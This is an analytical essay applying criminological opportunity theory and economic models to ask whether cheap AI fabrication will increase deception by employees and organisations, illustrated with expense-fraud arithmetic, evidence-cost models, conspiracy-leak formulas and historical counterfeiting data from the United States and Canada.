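# Whether easier fabrication leads institutions to deceive more often

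## How criminology explains offending by opportunity

Opportunity theory, a branch of criminology, holds that the number of offences depends on how easy, safe and rewarding it is to offend in a given setting, as well as on how many people are inclined to offend. Criminologists developed the theory by studying burglary, vandalism and car theft, and later extended it to fraud and other offences that people commit through their jobs. Making a convincing false receipt or research dataset once took skill, time or an accomplice. Generative AI, software that produces text, images and documents on request, now replaces much of that at almost no cost. If opportunity shapes how often people offend, professionals and the organisations they work for may now deceive more often, even if their characters and motives have not changed.

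### Deception at work

Deception means causing someone to believe something the deceiver knows is false. One way to deceive is fabrication, which means making a false record, document, image, dataset or source and presenting it as real. A sales manager who claims expenses for a dinner that never took place deceives her employer, who loses money and so has good reason to check. A lawyer who cites a judgment he knows is invented deceives the court, and often the client. His firm may not know, but it shares in the fee, so it has less reason to check. A manufacturer that publishes results from safety tests it never ran deceives the public, and the people best placed to notice work for the manufacturer. The manufacturer's conduct is institutional deception, which means deception by an organisation or someone acting for it.

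Opportunity theory concerns the choice to offend, so it does not cover careless falsehoods. A lawyer who pastes in a citation that an AI system made up, without checking it, misleads the court but does not choose to deceive it, because he believes the citation is real. The judge may punish him anyway. A rise in false citations could therefore come entirely from haste, with no change in how many lawyers are willing to lie.

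### Routine activities and rational choices

In their routine activity theory, published in 1979, Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued that a predatory crime happens when a likely offender and a suitable target meet in the absence of a capable guardian, meaning anyone whose presence would discourage the act. The guardian is seldom a police officer. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a paper for the British Home Office, Felson and Clarke (1998) mention neighbours, doormen and co-workers, who often guard a target without meaning to.

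Cohen and Felson took the supply of offenders as given, so on their account crime can rise without anyone's motives changing. The standard illustration is burglary in the United States and western Europe during the 1960s and 1970s, when more women took full-time paid work, which left more homes empty by day, and household electronics became light enough to carry off. According to Felson and Clarke, the best predictor of a year's burglary rate is the weight of the smallest television set on sale that year.

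The rational choice perspective, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke developed in the 1980s, describes the same events from the offender's side. Their book *The Reasoning Criminal* (1986) assumes that offenders seek some benefit and make decisions, however rudimentary, to get it. These decisions are usually poor because, according to Felson and Clarke, offenders have little time and bad information. They think more about the immediate gain and the chance that someone will stop them on the spot than about eventual punishment. Smith's *Rational Choice* allows for emotional benefits as well as money, and notes that critics have attacked the perspective's account of limited rationality since the mid-1980s.

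Both approaches require the analyst to study one narrow kind of offence at a time. A joyrider and a thief who strips cars for parts break the same law, but they want different cars and are deterred by different things. Similarly, rounding up a taxi fare and inventing a supplier are separate decisions, although an auditor might classify both as expenses fraud.

### Five ways to change a setting

Situational crime prevention applies the theory. It grew out of Home Office research in the early 1970s, and it changes the setting of a specific offence rather than the offender's character. In 1998, Felson and Clarke grouped its techniques under four headings: effort, risk, reward and excuses. Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief. Really? And So What?*, credits Richard Wortley with the argument that situations can also provoke people into offending, which led to a fifth heading.

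| Heading | Example from an office |
|---|---|
| Increase the effort | The finance department accepts only original receipts |
| Increase the risk | An independent auditor checks a sample of claims |
| Reduce the reward | Staff get a fixed daily allowance, so a padded bill earns them nothing |
| Reduce provocation | The employer repays expenses promptly, so staff have no grievance to settle |
| Remove excuses | The rules state which meals count as business, so nobody can plead confusion |

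Felson and Clarke's examples include original receipts, auditors and daily allowances. The receipt rule depends on honest employees being able to produce a receipt more easily than dishonest ones can forge one, an assumption nobody had much reason to spell out in 1998. A fixed allowance does not depend on that assumption.

### Who can interfere

Later writers divided the work of preventing an offence among three kinds of controller. Sampson and Eck (2008), in *Super Controllers*, match each kind to one element of a crime. A guardian protects the target. A handler has an emotional bond with the potential offender, as a parent or coach does, and wants to keep them out of trouble. A place manager owns the setting or works there, and cares about crime only as far as it interferes with running the place. In litigation, the clerk who checks citations is a guardian, the senior partner who trained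 a young lawyer can act as that lawyer's handler, and the staff who run the court's filing system are place managers. A company that runs an AI model for its users might also fill one of these roles.

In an essay on who discourages crime, Felson distinguishes people whose employer assigns them to do so from employees who do it alongside other work. An auditor is in the first group, but a colleague at the next desk, who is in the second, may well know that the trip to Leeds never happened.

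Controllers often have the means to act but don't use them. Sampson and Eck use the term super controller for any person or body that can give controllers the missing incentive. For instance, an insurer might threaten to raise a car rental company's premiums unless it does more to prevent thefts of its cars. The insurer affects theft only through the rental company. Sampson, Eck and Dunham (2010) use this relationship in *Super Controllers and Crime Prevention* to explain why controllers are sometimes absent or ineffective. Super controllers are especially relevant to institutional deception, because an organisation that deceives the public pays its own guardians and manages its own premises. A regulator, a court or an insurer can give these guardians and managers reasons to act that their employer will not.

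### Offenders who are supposed to be there

The best-known model of fraud by insiders is the fraud triangle. It is based on the work of the American criminologist Donald Cressey, who asked in the early 1950s why people in positions of financial trust violate that trust. *The Liminality of Fraud* (Harding, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) quotes his answer. Such people have a financial problem that they feel unable to share, they see that they can solve it secretly by abusing their position, and they find words for their conduct that let them go on thinking of themselves as trustworthy. These three conditions are now called pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. Later authors have added capability and arrogance.

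Harding and colleagues object that the fraud triangle fits only people who took their jobs in good faith, and misses organised criminals who look for openings. The objection matters less for ordinary professionals, since most of them did start in good faith. The triangle fits institutional deception less well, because a whole department shares the pressure of a sales target that nobody can meet. Support for the rationalisation side is also mixed. Convicted fraudsters whom Schuchter and Levi interviewed for a 2016 study did not recognise rationalisation in themselves. They described an inner voice that spoke against the fraud and grew quieter as the fraud went on.

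Michael Benson and Sally Simpson applied routine activity theory and related theories to white-collar crime. Their *Explaining White Collar Crime* describes such crimes as almost always perversions of legitimate economic activity. In *Situational Crime Prevention and White-Collar Crime*, Benson (2016) identifies three features that set them apart: the offender has legitimate access to the target, is at a distance from the victim, and does something that looks like ordinary business. Blocking access can stop a burglar, but an accounts clerk needs access to do the job. The victims may be scattered members of the public who never learn of their loss.

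Benson and Simpson think of opportunity in terms of credible oversight and lure, which is whatever makes the offence attractive. Benson counts regulators, criminal and civil law, and the news media as sources of oversight. An offender must also know a technique, such as how to make a false invoice that passes for a real one. In *White-Collar Crime*, Benson, Simpson and colleagues assume that every offence depends on the offender recognising the opportunity for it.

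White-collar crime is harder to prevent than crime in a car park. Controls affect honest staff as well as dishonest ones, and Benson also reports the complaint that situational prevention of white-collar crime is just regulation renamed. The complaint has some force, but an advocate could reply that the five headings at least help a regulator identify which part of the decision to offend a rule is meant to change.

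### The British gas case

Evidence about suicide did the most to persuade opportunity theorists. British homes once burned gas made from coal, which contained a high level of poisonous carbon monoxide. During the 1960s suppliers began making gas from oil instead, and then replaced it with natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. They did this to save money, so the change had nothing to do with anyone's state of mind.

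Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, followed the effect in England and Wales. In 1963 there were 5,714 suicides, including 2,368 by domestic gas. In 1975 there were 3,693, of which 23 were by gas. The yearly figures that Felson and Clarke reprint indicate how far people turned to other methods. There were 1,857 fewer gas suicides in 1970 than in 1963, and 83 more suicides by all other methods. By 1975, gas suicides had fallen by 2,345 from their 1963 level, while suicides by other methods had risen by 324.

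A general improvement in people's lives does not explain the drop. Kreitman (1976), in *The Coal Gas Story*, found that gas suicides declined in every age and sex group, in step with the gas's carbon monoxide content. Unemployment was rising at the time, and so were suicides in most other European countries. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, Unemployment, and Domestic Gas Detoxification in Britain*, calculated a correlation of +0.88 between unemployment and suicides by methods other than gas from 1955 to 1980. That suggests the modest increase in suicides by other methods was partly due to economic hardship, and not only to people switching from gas, though a correlation over 26 years of trending figures cannot prove it.

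Clarke and Mayhew concluded that people choose suicide when moral restraints have weakened and they have access to a means that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. When that means was no longer available, many did not look for another, even though suicide seems the act least likely to depend on convenience. Criminologists inferred that if losing an opportunity can stop someone with so strong a motive, it should more readily stop someone with the weaker motive behind a theft or a false claim.

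The case is strong, but less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. Suicide fell by 35 per cent from 1963 to 1975, but 1963 was a peak, and the fall from 1958 to 1977 was 26 per cent. Scotland and the Netherlands also changed their gas, apparently with less effect on suicide. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, argued that suicides by other methods happened to be rising there at the same time, which hid the benefit. They may be right, but the totals would look much the same if people had switched methods.

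Felson and Clarke hold that if removing an opportunity reduces crime, nobody can deny that adding one increases it. But the gas figures show only the effect of removing an opportunity, and adding one may work differently. People had known of the old method for decades, whereas a new means of offending has to become familiar before anyone uses it, and employers may tighten their checks in the meantime.

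### Motive against opportunity

For most of the twentieth century criminologists asked why some people become offenders, and many still think that is the better question. Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi's self-control theory (1990) traces offending to a weak ability, formed in childhood, to resist immediate gratification. Strain theory traces it to the gap between what people are expected to achieve and what they can achieve honestly. Cultural theories hold that people learn from colleagues which lies are acceptable, and Harding and colleagues cite a version that adds the "bad bushel" and the "bad crop" to the familiar "bad apple". These theories matter for offices because two firms with the same expenses software and the same auditor can still receive very different numbers of false claims.

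The Behavioural Insights Team's *The Crime Conundrum & the Risk of Getting It Wrong*, which draws on the work of the criminologist Per-Olof Wikström, raises a more radical objection. It argues that the reason most people do not commit crimes most of the time is that they do not see crime as an option. If so, making receipts easier to forge will not affect an accountant who has never thought of forging one.

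Edwin Sutherland, the sociologist who introduced the idea of white-collar crime, wrote in 1947 that providing an opportunity was perhaps the least important way a situation contributes to crime. According to Clarke, Sutherland later changed his mind in a paper he left unpublished, and named embezzlement among the crimes that depend partly on opportunity. Early critics of situational crime prevention still held the older view. They thought opportunity determined only when and where a crime took place, so an offender who met an obstacle would go elsewhere. Later evaluations have mostly not supported that prediction.

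Felson and Clarke reply that no crime can occur without an opportunity, while plenty of people from harsh backgrounds never offend. This alone proves little, since every house fire needs oxygen, but oxygen does not explain why one house burns and its neighbour does not. Clarke later gives a better answer. He separates theories of criminality, which explain who is inclined to offend, from theories of crime, which explain why offences happen, and points out that explaining the inclination does not explain the offence. He also borrows Paul Ekblom's distinction between near and far causes. An unguarded till influences the decision to steal as someone makes it, while that person's childhood influences it from years before. One can accept both points and still believe that character and culture explain most of the difference between one employee and another. But character and culture are less useful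 for explaining a sudden rise in offending across a whole profession, since neither usually changes that fast.

Opportunity explanations of crime draw on evidence that ordinary people respond to temptation. In American studies of the 1920s, researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, to lie about it and to steal coins. Few resisted every time, and most were honest on some occasions and dishonest on others. Clarke concedes that minor misconduct by children in an artificial setting is very different from adult crime.

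His most far-reaching claim is that easy opportunities can draw generally law-abiding people into specific offences if they encounter such opportunities regularly, "especially in their occupations". He adds that the evidence for this and his other claims needs strengthening. How much the claim matters in a given office depends on its marginal offenders, the people who deceive at one level of effort or risk but would not at a slightly higher one. In a firm with no such people, making forgery easier would not make it more common.

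## What the theory predicts when fabrication becomes cheap

How many marginal offenders a workplace has depends on what people there could gain from a deception and what it would cost them. One inequality covers both. A person fabricates if

b > e + p·s + m

where b is the gain, e the effort of making the fake, p the chance of detection, s the sanction that follows detection, and m the moral cost. Effort means time, skill, money and other people's help, all converted into money. The sanction is everything the person loses on detection, from repaying the claim to losing the job. The moral cost is the smallest sum that would overcome the person's reluctance to lie. It is close to zero for some people and higher than any plausible gain for others.

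The gain from a fabricated document is often smaller than the figure on it. In April 2025 the University of Technology Sydney published an example in which a marketing consultant uses an image generator to make receipts for $4,000 of made-up expenses. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the consultant saves $1,200 in tax, which is the gain, b.

The inequality simplifies an older economic theory of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that a person offends if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring in another activity. On this view, offenders have much the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker combined a person's willingness to break the law with other influences, such as legal income, in a catch-all variable. The inequality gives willingness its own term, m, because people in the same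 office, with the same receipts and auditor, differ mainly in that willingness.

Becker's comparison with other activities matters when the alternative to fabrication is work. A consultant who invents forty interviews gets the fee without conducting them. Generative AI makes faking the interviews easier, but it also makes transcribing and summarising real ones easier, which reduces the gain from cheating, so the net effect could be either more fabrication or less.

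The inequality also treats a 5 per cent chance of losing $400 as being as bad as a certain loss of $20, but real people may not. Becker noted a widespread belief among judges that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and showed that this would follow if offenders liked risk. If offenders instead give little thought to distant punishment, as Felson and Clarke hold, effort should deter them more than an expected sanction of the same size, because the effort is immediate and certain. A fall in the effort required would then matter more than the inequality implies.

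### A worked example

Suppose an employee could claim $50 for a dinner that never took place. Faking a convincing receipt takes $20 worth of time and effort. The finance department catches one fake in twenty, and an employee who is caught loses $400, so the expected penalty is $20. That leaves an expected profit of $10, and only employees whose scruples can be overcome by less than $10 will cheat. If the amount needed to overcome them is spread evenly from $0 to $500 across the staff, 2 per cent will cheat.

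An image generator then cuts the effort to $1. Everyone with a moral cost below $29, or 5.8 per cent of staff, now cheats. That share has nearly tripled, although nobody's moral cost has changed.

| Claim | Effort | Chance of detection | Who cheats | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $20 | 5% | Moral cost below $10 | 2% |
| $50 | $1 | 5% | Moral cost below $29 | 5.8% |
| $50 | $1 | 12% | Moral cost below $1 | 0.2% |
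| $30 | $20 | 5% | Nobody | 0% |
| $30 | $1 | 5% | Moral cost below $9 | 1.8% |

The employer can undo the change by catching more fakes. Raising the detection rate from 5 per cent to 9.75 per cent would cancel the effect of the image generator. At 12 per cent, only 0.2 per cent of staff would cheat, fewer than before receipts became easy to forge. But the generator may also lower the detection rate if its receipts look better than the ones people used to make by hand.

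The example assumes that moral costs are evenly spread to keep the arithmetic simple, and the result depends on that assumption. If nobody in the firm has a moral cost between $10 and $29, the cut in effort changes nothing. That could easily happen in a firm where a few people would cheat for any profit and the rest never consider it.

People may also feel less moral reluctance to deceive when fabrication takes less effort. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that generative AI shortens the time between intending a deception and carrying it out. People then have less time to reconsider than they did when, for example, altering a receipt took an evening.

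### Why readers trust documents

Courts, regulators, and employers who ask for receipts rely on evidence that costs more to fake than to produce honestly. Sanchirico (2001) models this in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*. In his example, a regulation costs each firm $100,000 to obey, and the regulator fines a firm $130,000 unless it presents evidence of compliance. A firm that has complied can produce the evidence for $20,000. A firm that has not would have to spend $140,000 to fake it, so it would rather pay the fine. Compliance therefore costs $120,000 in total and non-compliance costs $130,000, so the firm complies.

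At first, cheaper faking doesn't change what a firm does. At $125,000, a firm that had broken the rule would fake the evidence instead of paying the fine, but obeying the rule would still be cheaper. Once faking costs less than $120,000, it is cheaper for the firm to ignore the regulation, for example by not filtering its waste water, and fake the evidence. In Sanchirico's extreme case, the evidence costs every firm $50 whether or not it has complied, so it doesn't deter violations at all.

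His firms are identical and have no scruples, so real industries would change more gradually. The example still explains why people trust some kinds of evidence more than others. Sanchirico notes that false witnesses need intensive coaching and may want payment for their time and risk, whereas truthful witnesses tend to agree even when asked unexpected questions. He doubts that the threat of prosecution for perjury does much to keep testimony honest, since a second court would need evidence of the lie, and that evidence raises the same problem.

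Rules that pay out only once evidence reaches a threshold give people just below it a particular reason to fabricate. Sanchirico and Triantis (2004), in *Evidence Arbitrage*, imagine a buyer who receives a fixed sum for showing a court at least 50 broken widgets. A buyer with 45 has a strong incentive to fake five more, while a buyer with three would have to fake too many to make it worthwhile. Faking the rest is worthwhile for a buyer with at least 40. If each fake costs less to make, it will also be worthwhile for buyers with weaker cases.

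Readers may give documents less weight when they become easier to fabricate. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for one-off tasks. Before the mass adoption of large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, employers valued proposals tailored to their job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average raised an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals took effort, and applicants who wrote them were more likely to finish the job successfully. After the models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and the proposals no longer predicted who would do the job well.

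The study shows that readers can lose confidence in a kind of document within a few years. It does not show that people lied more, because asking a chatbot for help with a proposal is not deception. When readers lose confidence in a kind of document, a forger gains less from faking it, which lowers b. Honest people lose as well. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carried no information, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

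Readers may also turn to evidence that is harder to fake. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, cite research in which employers gave more weight to work histories after an AI writing tool arrived. They also mention that ACCA, a professional body for accountants, began moving its remote exams to test centres in March 2026. Their mathematical model suggests that a signal can still be useful when imitation is cheap. In one version, workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own but cannot sell it. Employers can still tell which workers are able, but unless AI output is very cheap, the most able workers have to work harder than before to stand out from those who buy it.

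### Predictions for individuals

The theory predicts that people who already fabricate will switch to AI wherever it is cheaper. An employee who used to alter old receipts in an image editor now generates new ones with AI, and the employer loses no more than before. The number of AI-made fakes can therefore rise steeply while the total number of fakes stays the same. Not everyone will switch. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) reports that underground sellers of false identity documents still appeared to rely mainly on ready-made templates and ordinary image editing. Those methods were already cheap, and an image generator cannot produce the physical security features of a real card.

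Small deceptions should increase by the largest percentage. In the worked example, nobody would fake a $30 claim if faking the receipt took effort worth $20, but 1.8 per cent of staff would if it took effort worth $1. On the same assumptions, this drop in effort raises cheating by 190 per cent on a $50 claim but by only 12 per cent on a $200 claim, because saving $19 of effort matters less when more money is at stake. The average fake claim should therefore get smaller, even if the total amount lost goes up.

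Some of the increase should come from people who could not have made a convincing fake before. A graphic designer could already forge a letterhead in minutes, so AI helps the designer less than it helps a colleague who has never opened an image editor. *The Generative AI Paradox* likewise predicts that falling costs will increase the number of people able to deceive.

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, draw on Toyama's argument that technology magnifies the intentions and abilities people already have. They also expect AI to lower the barriers for novice criminals, so they do not treat the two ideas as opposed. But the ideas lead to different expectations about who commits the extra offences. Most of the increase should come from people who were already cheating if AI mainly magnifies what people already intend and can do, but there should be many first-time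 offenders too if opportunity draws in marginal offenders.

Deception should increase most where readers trusted a document because it was hard to fake. A photograph of a dented car used to require a dented car or some skill with an image editor, so an insurer could reasonably rely on it. A typed statement that the car has a dent was always easy to produce, and AI changes little about it. The increase may not last, because insurers can stop accepting photographs. It should be greatest after forgery becomes easy and before readers notice.

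Little should change where someone checks claims against an independent source instead of examining the document. If an employer compares every dinner claim with the restaurant's records, the chance of detecting an invented dinner is close to 1. The expected sanction is then nearly $400, so saving $19 on the receipt doesn't make a false $50 claim worthwhile.

### Deception that needs accomplices

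Organisations already have staff they can assign to fabricate documents, and can pay for more. If a false safety report is worth $5 million in sales to a company, reducing the cost of writing it from $50,000 to $500 barely affects the decision to produce it. Some researchers similarly argue that production costs never limited misinformation.

Besides paying the people who carry out a deception, an organisation needs them to agree to it and then keep quiet. Suppose a false report needs five employees, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that all five agree is about 33 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if the report needs only two. Anyone who refuses also knows about the plan and may tell someone.

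Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, put the risk of a leak into a formula. If N people know a secret, and each has a chance q of exposing it in a year, the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t·[1 − (1 − q)^N])

where exp is the exponential function. For a small group the result is close to t × N × q, so doubling the number of people who know roughly doubles the risk.

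Grimes estimated q from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the withholding of treatment from African-American men with syphilis in the Tuskegee study, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. His estimates range from about 4 to about 245 in a million. At the lowest rate, roughly 2,500 people can keep a secret for five years with a 5 per cent chance of exposure. At the highest, only about 42 people can.

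At the highest of these rates, ten people who keep a secret for five years run a 1.2 per cent risk of a leak. But Grimes deliberately counted too many insiders, which lowers the estimated risk per person. For the FBI he used 500 staff, although only 28 were dedicated hair analysts. If only those 28 had known, his method would give a rate of about 0.44 per cent a year, and the risk for ten people over five years would be 19 per cent. The formula is therefore a better guide to how risk grows with the number of insiders than to how large it is in any particular office.

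It also depends on the strong assumptions that everyone in the count knows the secret and is equally likely to reveal it, whatever the others do, that a single leak ends the deception, and that outsiders never discover it. Two of Grimes's own cases do not fit these assumptions well. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about the bad forensic work, and they ignored him for years. People raised ethical questions about Tuskegee in the mid-1960s, but the study was not exposed until 1972. Grimes also accepts that using only exposed secrets may make his rates too high, though he thinks his other choices more than compensate.

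The 2016 formula also has a mathematical flaw, because the total chance of exposure it gives can fall over time when conspirators die or leave. That is impossible, since a secret that has come out stays out. Grimes's later version, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids this by adding up the risk as the group changes. The two versions agree when the group's size is constant.

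An AI tool may help a dishonest organisation more by removing the need for accomplices than by reducing wages. A false product test might once have required a technician to invent the readings, a statistician to analyse them and a photographer to stage the pictures. A manager with an AI tool can do all three jobs alone, so nobody else has to be persuaded or learns of the plan by being asked to help. Similarly, an employee who once needed a friendly supplier to issue a false invoice can now produce it alone. However, the tool may refuse. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, under which Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, much as an employee might refuse to break antitrust law. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems refuse dishonest orders as often as people do.

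AI replaces the people who make the false documents, but other people may still know the truth. Laboratory staff, for example, know that nobody tested the product, even if AI wrote the report. AI should therefore help deceivers most when few people would have witnessed the real event, as with a survey supposedly carried out by one contractor. It should help least when everyone at a factory would know whether the event happened. If the argument is right, institutional deceptions of a given size should involve fewer people than they used to. Exposed cases might understate the change, because deceptions that involve fewer people are less likely to come out.

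### What would count against the theory

The clearest evidence against the theory would be if fabrication became much easier across many workplaces, while gains, checks and penalties stayed the same, and the total number of fakes did not rise. A defender could reply that none of these workplaces had any marginal offenders, meaning people who would fabricate if it took less effort. That is believable for one firm but not for thousands, and if defenders could always give that reply, the theory would predict nothing.

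An increase in fabrication could also count against the theory, depending on where it happened and who was responsible. If fakes increased as much where employers verify every claim as where they only look at receipts, the cause would more likely be something else, such as falling wages or a change in what colleagues consider acceptable. And if nearly all the extra fakes came from people who were already cheating, easier fabrication would have led them to produce more fakes without drawing in new offenders.

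Counts of detected fakes cannot settle these questions alone. New detection software can raise the count when the true number is flat, and more convincing fakes can lower it when the true number is rising. Auditors could get a better answer by randomly sampling claims from before and after fabrication became easy, and checking each one with the restaurant, laboratory or court that supposedly produced the document.

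## Banknotes, cheques and tax claims: what happened when the effort of forgery changed

Forgery became much easier or much harder several times before generative AI, and in a few cases police, central banks or tax officials counted the fakes before and after. Economists call such events natural experiments because researchers can compare people's behaviour before and after a change they did not arrange. In most of these cases forgery became harder, and banknotes are the main case in which it became easier.

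### American banknotes

For most of the twentieth century a counterfeiter needed engraved plates and an offset press, a bulky machine that few people owned or could operate. Chant (2004), in *Counterfeiting*, dates the change to the early 1990s, when good colour photocopiers and ink-jet printers sharply lowered the cost. They also lowered the risk, because a counterfeiter with a press had to hide the machine and a large batch of notes, while someone with an ink-jet printer can print a few notes and spend them the same day.

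Digital equipment produced less than 1 per cent of the fake notes detected in the United States in 1995 and 54 per cent in 2005, according to *Is That Real?* (2006), a National Research Council report on threats to the currency. Yet the report put the value of fakes accepted as genuine in the country at a roughly constant $40 million to $50 million a year.

The claim that the total was constant rests on one official's presentation to the committee, which published no yearly figures. If the claim is right, it suggests that forgers changed their tools but forged no more than before. However, the committee's own table for the 2005 fiscal year, based on Secret Service data, gives a total of $56.2 million, which is above the range.

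| How the fakes were made | Usual maker | Passed in the US | Seized in the US | Passed abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink-jet printer | Hobbyist or petty criminal | $29.2m | $5.9m | $0.03m |
| Colour copier or similar | Hobbyist or petty criminal | $2.2m | $0.8m | $0.01m |
| Offset press in the US | Professional | $2.3m | $1.6m | $0.07m |
| Offset press abroad | Professional | $21.2m | $1.3m | $0.75m |
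| Intaglio press abroad | State-sponsored group | $1.4m | $5.1m | $3.9m |
| Total | | $56.2m | $14.7m | $4.8m |

(Intaglio is the engraved-plate process that governments use for genuine notes.)

Even if the total was flat, amateur forgery may have grown while professional forgery shrank. If fakes worth $45 million passed in 1995, nearly all from presses, then the value of press-made fakes had fallen to $24.9 million by 2005, when notes made on printers and copiers accounted for another $31.3 million. Policing may explain part of the decline in press-made notes. Seizures of fake dollars abroad fell from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005, after the Secret Service shut down large operations, particularly in Colombia.

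The dollar value of fakes also does not show the number of offences. Amateurs mostly copy the $20 note and professionals often copy the $100 note, so the same value can represent up to five times as many fakes if amateurs made them. But the stock of genuine dollars was growing by about 6.5 per cent a year, so a constant value of fakes was a shrinking share of the money in use.

The typical counterfeiter had changed as well. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) describes a class of "opportunist" counterfeiters, whom the earlier report called hobbyists. They are young adults with a median age of "perhaps 18", which seems to be an impression more than a measurement. They work alone, using equipment they acquired for legitimate purposes and techniques they look up on the internet. They print a few notes at a time, then spend them in shops or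 pass them through friends. Shops and banks catch most of these notes at or near the first sale.

This is close to what opportunity theory predicts for marginal offenders, since very few 18-year-olds would have bought an offset press. It does not prove that they turned to crime because of the printer, since some may already have been committing other petty crimes and neither report followed individuals over time.

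Ink-jet printers made forgery easier everywhere, but the fakes made on them succeeded mainly where cashiers barely looked at the notes. About two-thirds of US currency by value was held abroad, but the table shows only $4.8 million in fakes passed there. Printers and copiers made 56 per cent of the fakes passed at home, by value, and less than 1 per cent of those passed abroad. The National Research Council explains that foreign cash handlers examine dollars more carefully, so a forger needs a press and good paper to fool them.

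The committee warns that the foreign figure is unreliable, and much of the currency abroad is kept as savings rather than spent. These weaknesses in the comparison could account for some of the difference in totals, but they explain less well why nearly all the fakes passed abroad came from printing presses.

### The Canadian surge

Canadians could buy the same printers, and counterfeiting there rose steeply. *The prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada and its impact on direct victims*, a Bank of Canada model affidavit for use in court, lists 21,200 counterfeit notes passed in 1992. The bank's *Annual Report 2006* (2007) lists 552,700 for 2004, about 26 times as many. The number of genuine notes in circulation grew by only 39 per cent between 1992 and 2006.

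The decline was almost as steep, from 470 fakes per million genuine notes in 2004 to 133 by July 2007, according to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police assessment *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007). The Bank of Canada's *The prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada*, a later version of the affidavit, reports 22,478 fakes passed in 2024, which is 96 per cent below the peak, although counterfeiters still use ink-jet printers and colour copiers.

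The National Research Council put Canada's rate at 1,000 per million, more than twice the police figure, and the American rate at 5. Both numbers come from a 2005 presentation by the banknote company De La Rue. The RCMP assessment reports more than 648,000 fakes passed in 2004, but that total includes notes the police seized before anyone accepted them, according to the RCMP's *Currency Counterfeiting Statistics*. None of these discrepancies is large enough to cast doubt on the surge or to bring Canada's rate near the American one.

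Cheap printing alone cannot explain when the surge came. Chant reports that photocopies and ink-jet prints already made up 98 per cent of detected fakes by 2000. Yet the total number of detected fakes that year was no higher than in 1997.

| Year | Fake Canadian notes passed and seized |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 109,918 |
| 2000 | 104,653 |
| 2002 | 224,307 |
| 2003 | 497,625 |
| 2004 | 648,323 |
| 2005 | 422,447 |
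| 2007 | 163,520 |

The RCMP points to several later developments. Scanners, image software and good printers spread to ordinary homes around the turn of the century. Forgers learned to imitate the colour-shifting foil patch, which the Bank of Canada had added to its notes to defeat colour copiers and which had worked for about a decade. In 2001 the Bank issued new $5 and $10 notes with very few security features, and forgers quickly began copying them. But those notes were a minor part of the problem. Of the fakes passed in 2004, about 22 per cent were $10 notes and 65 per cent were $20 notes.

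So the worst year came a decade or more after the technology arrived. This was partly because the equipment had to get better and cheaper, and probably also because people had to learn what it could do. A researcher whose data ended in 2000 could reasonably have concluded that ink-jet printers changed the methods Canadians used to forge money but had only a modest effect on the amount forged.

From 2004 the Bank issued notes with a holographic stripe, a watermark portrait, a colour-shifting thread and a number visible only against the light. It also trained shop staff to look for these features and withdrew older notes. The RCMP concluded that the new features had "eliminated the hobbyists", while professionals found ways to copy the features. One group in Toronto, which police broke up in June 2006, had produced more than $9 million in fakes, including copies of the striped notes.

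"Eliminated" is too strong, because the same assessment describes amateurs at work in Winnipeg and attributes most production in Quebec to people working alone. Still, casual forgers gave up first, as the theory predicts, because a modest increase in the effort required stops them but not well-equipped gangs.

Canada had been through a similar cycle before. In 1973 forgers pushed the counterfeiting rate for the $50 note above 950 per million, according to the Bank of Canada's *The Canadian Journey* (2010). The Bank responded with multicoloured notes whose tints were hard to reproduce on an offset press, and the number of fakes fell.

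Policing is one of two rival explanations for the fall after 2004 that deserve serious consideration. The special counterfeiting teams began work only in 2006, too late to have started the decline, but an earlier investigation in British Columbia dealt with a group behind roughly a fifth of the value of all fakes in 2004. A single raid on a group that large can lower the national figure noticeably.

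The other is displacement, in which offenders who are blocked switch to another tool, place, time, target or method. The RCMP believed that organised criminals and hobbyists were moving into payment card fraud, which by 2007 cost almost $400 million a year. The annual value of fake notes fell by less than $10 million from its peak, so every former counterfeiter could have moved to cards and stolen just as much without noticeably changing the card fraud total. The fall in counterfeiting therefore shows that fewer people forged banknotes, but not how many stopped stealing.

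The Canadian figures also can't separate the effect of effort from the effect of checking, because a holographic stripe makes a note harder to print and gives the cashier something to look for. The contrast with the United States helps a little. Printing became cheap in both countries at about the same time, so cheap printing alone cannot explain why counterfeiting surged in Canada while the total stayed roughly flat in the United States. Something else affected how many fakes succeeded, and the obvious candidates are the quality of the notes and how carefully people checked them.

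But the two countries also differed in the strength of enforcement, the denominations people used and the share of the currency held abroad. One total is in dollars and the other in notes. Other obstacles to forgery also appeared during these years, including currency detection in scanners and image software, and tracking dots from some colour printers. Comparing dollars at home with dollars abroad gives better evidence that checking matters, because the notes are the same.

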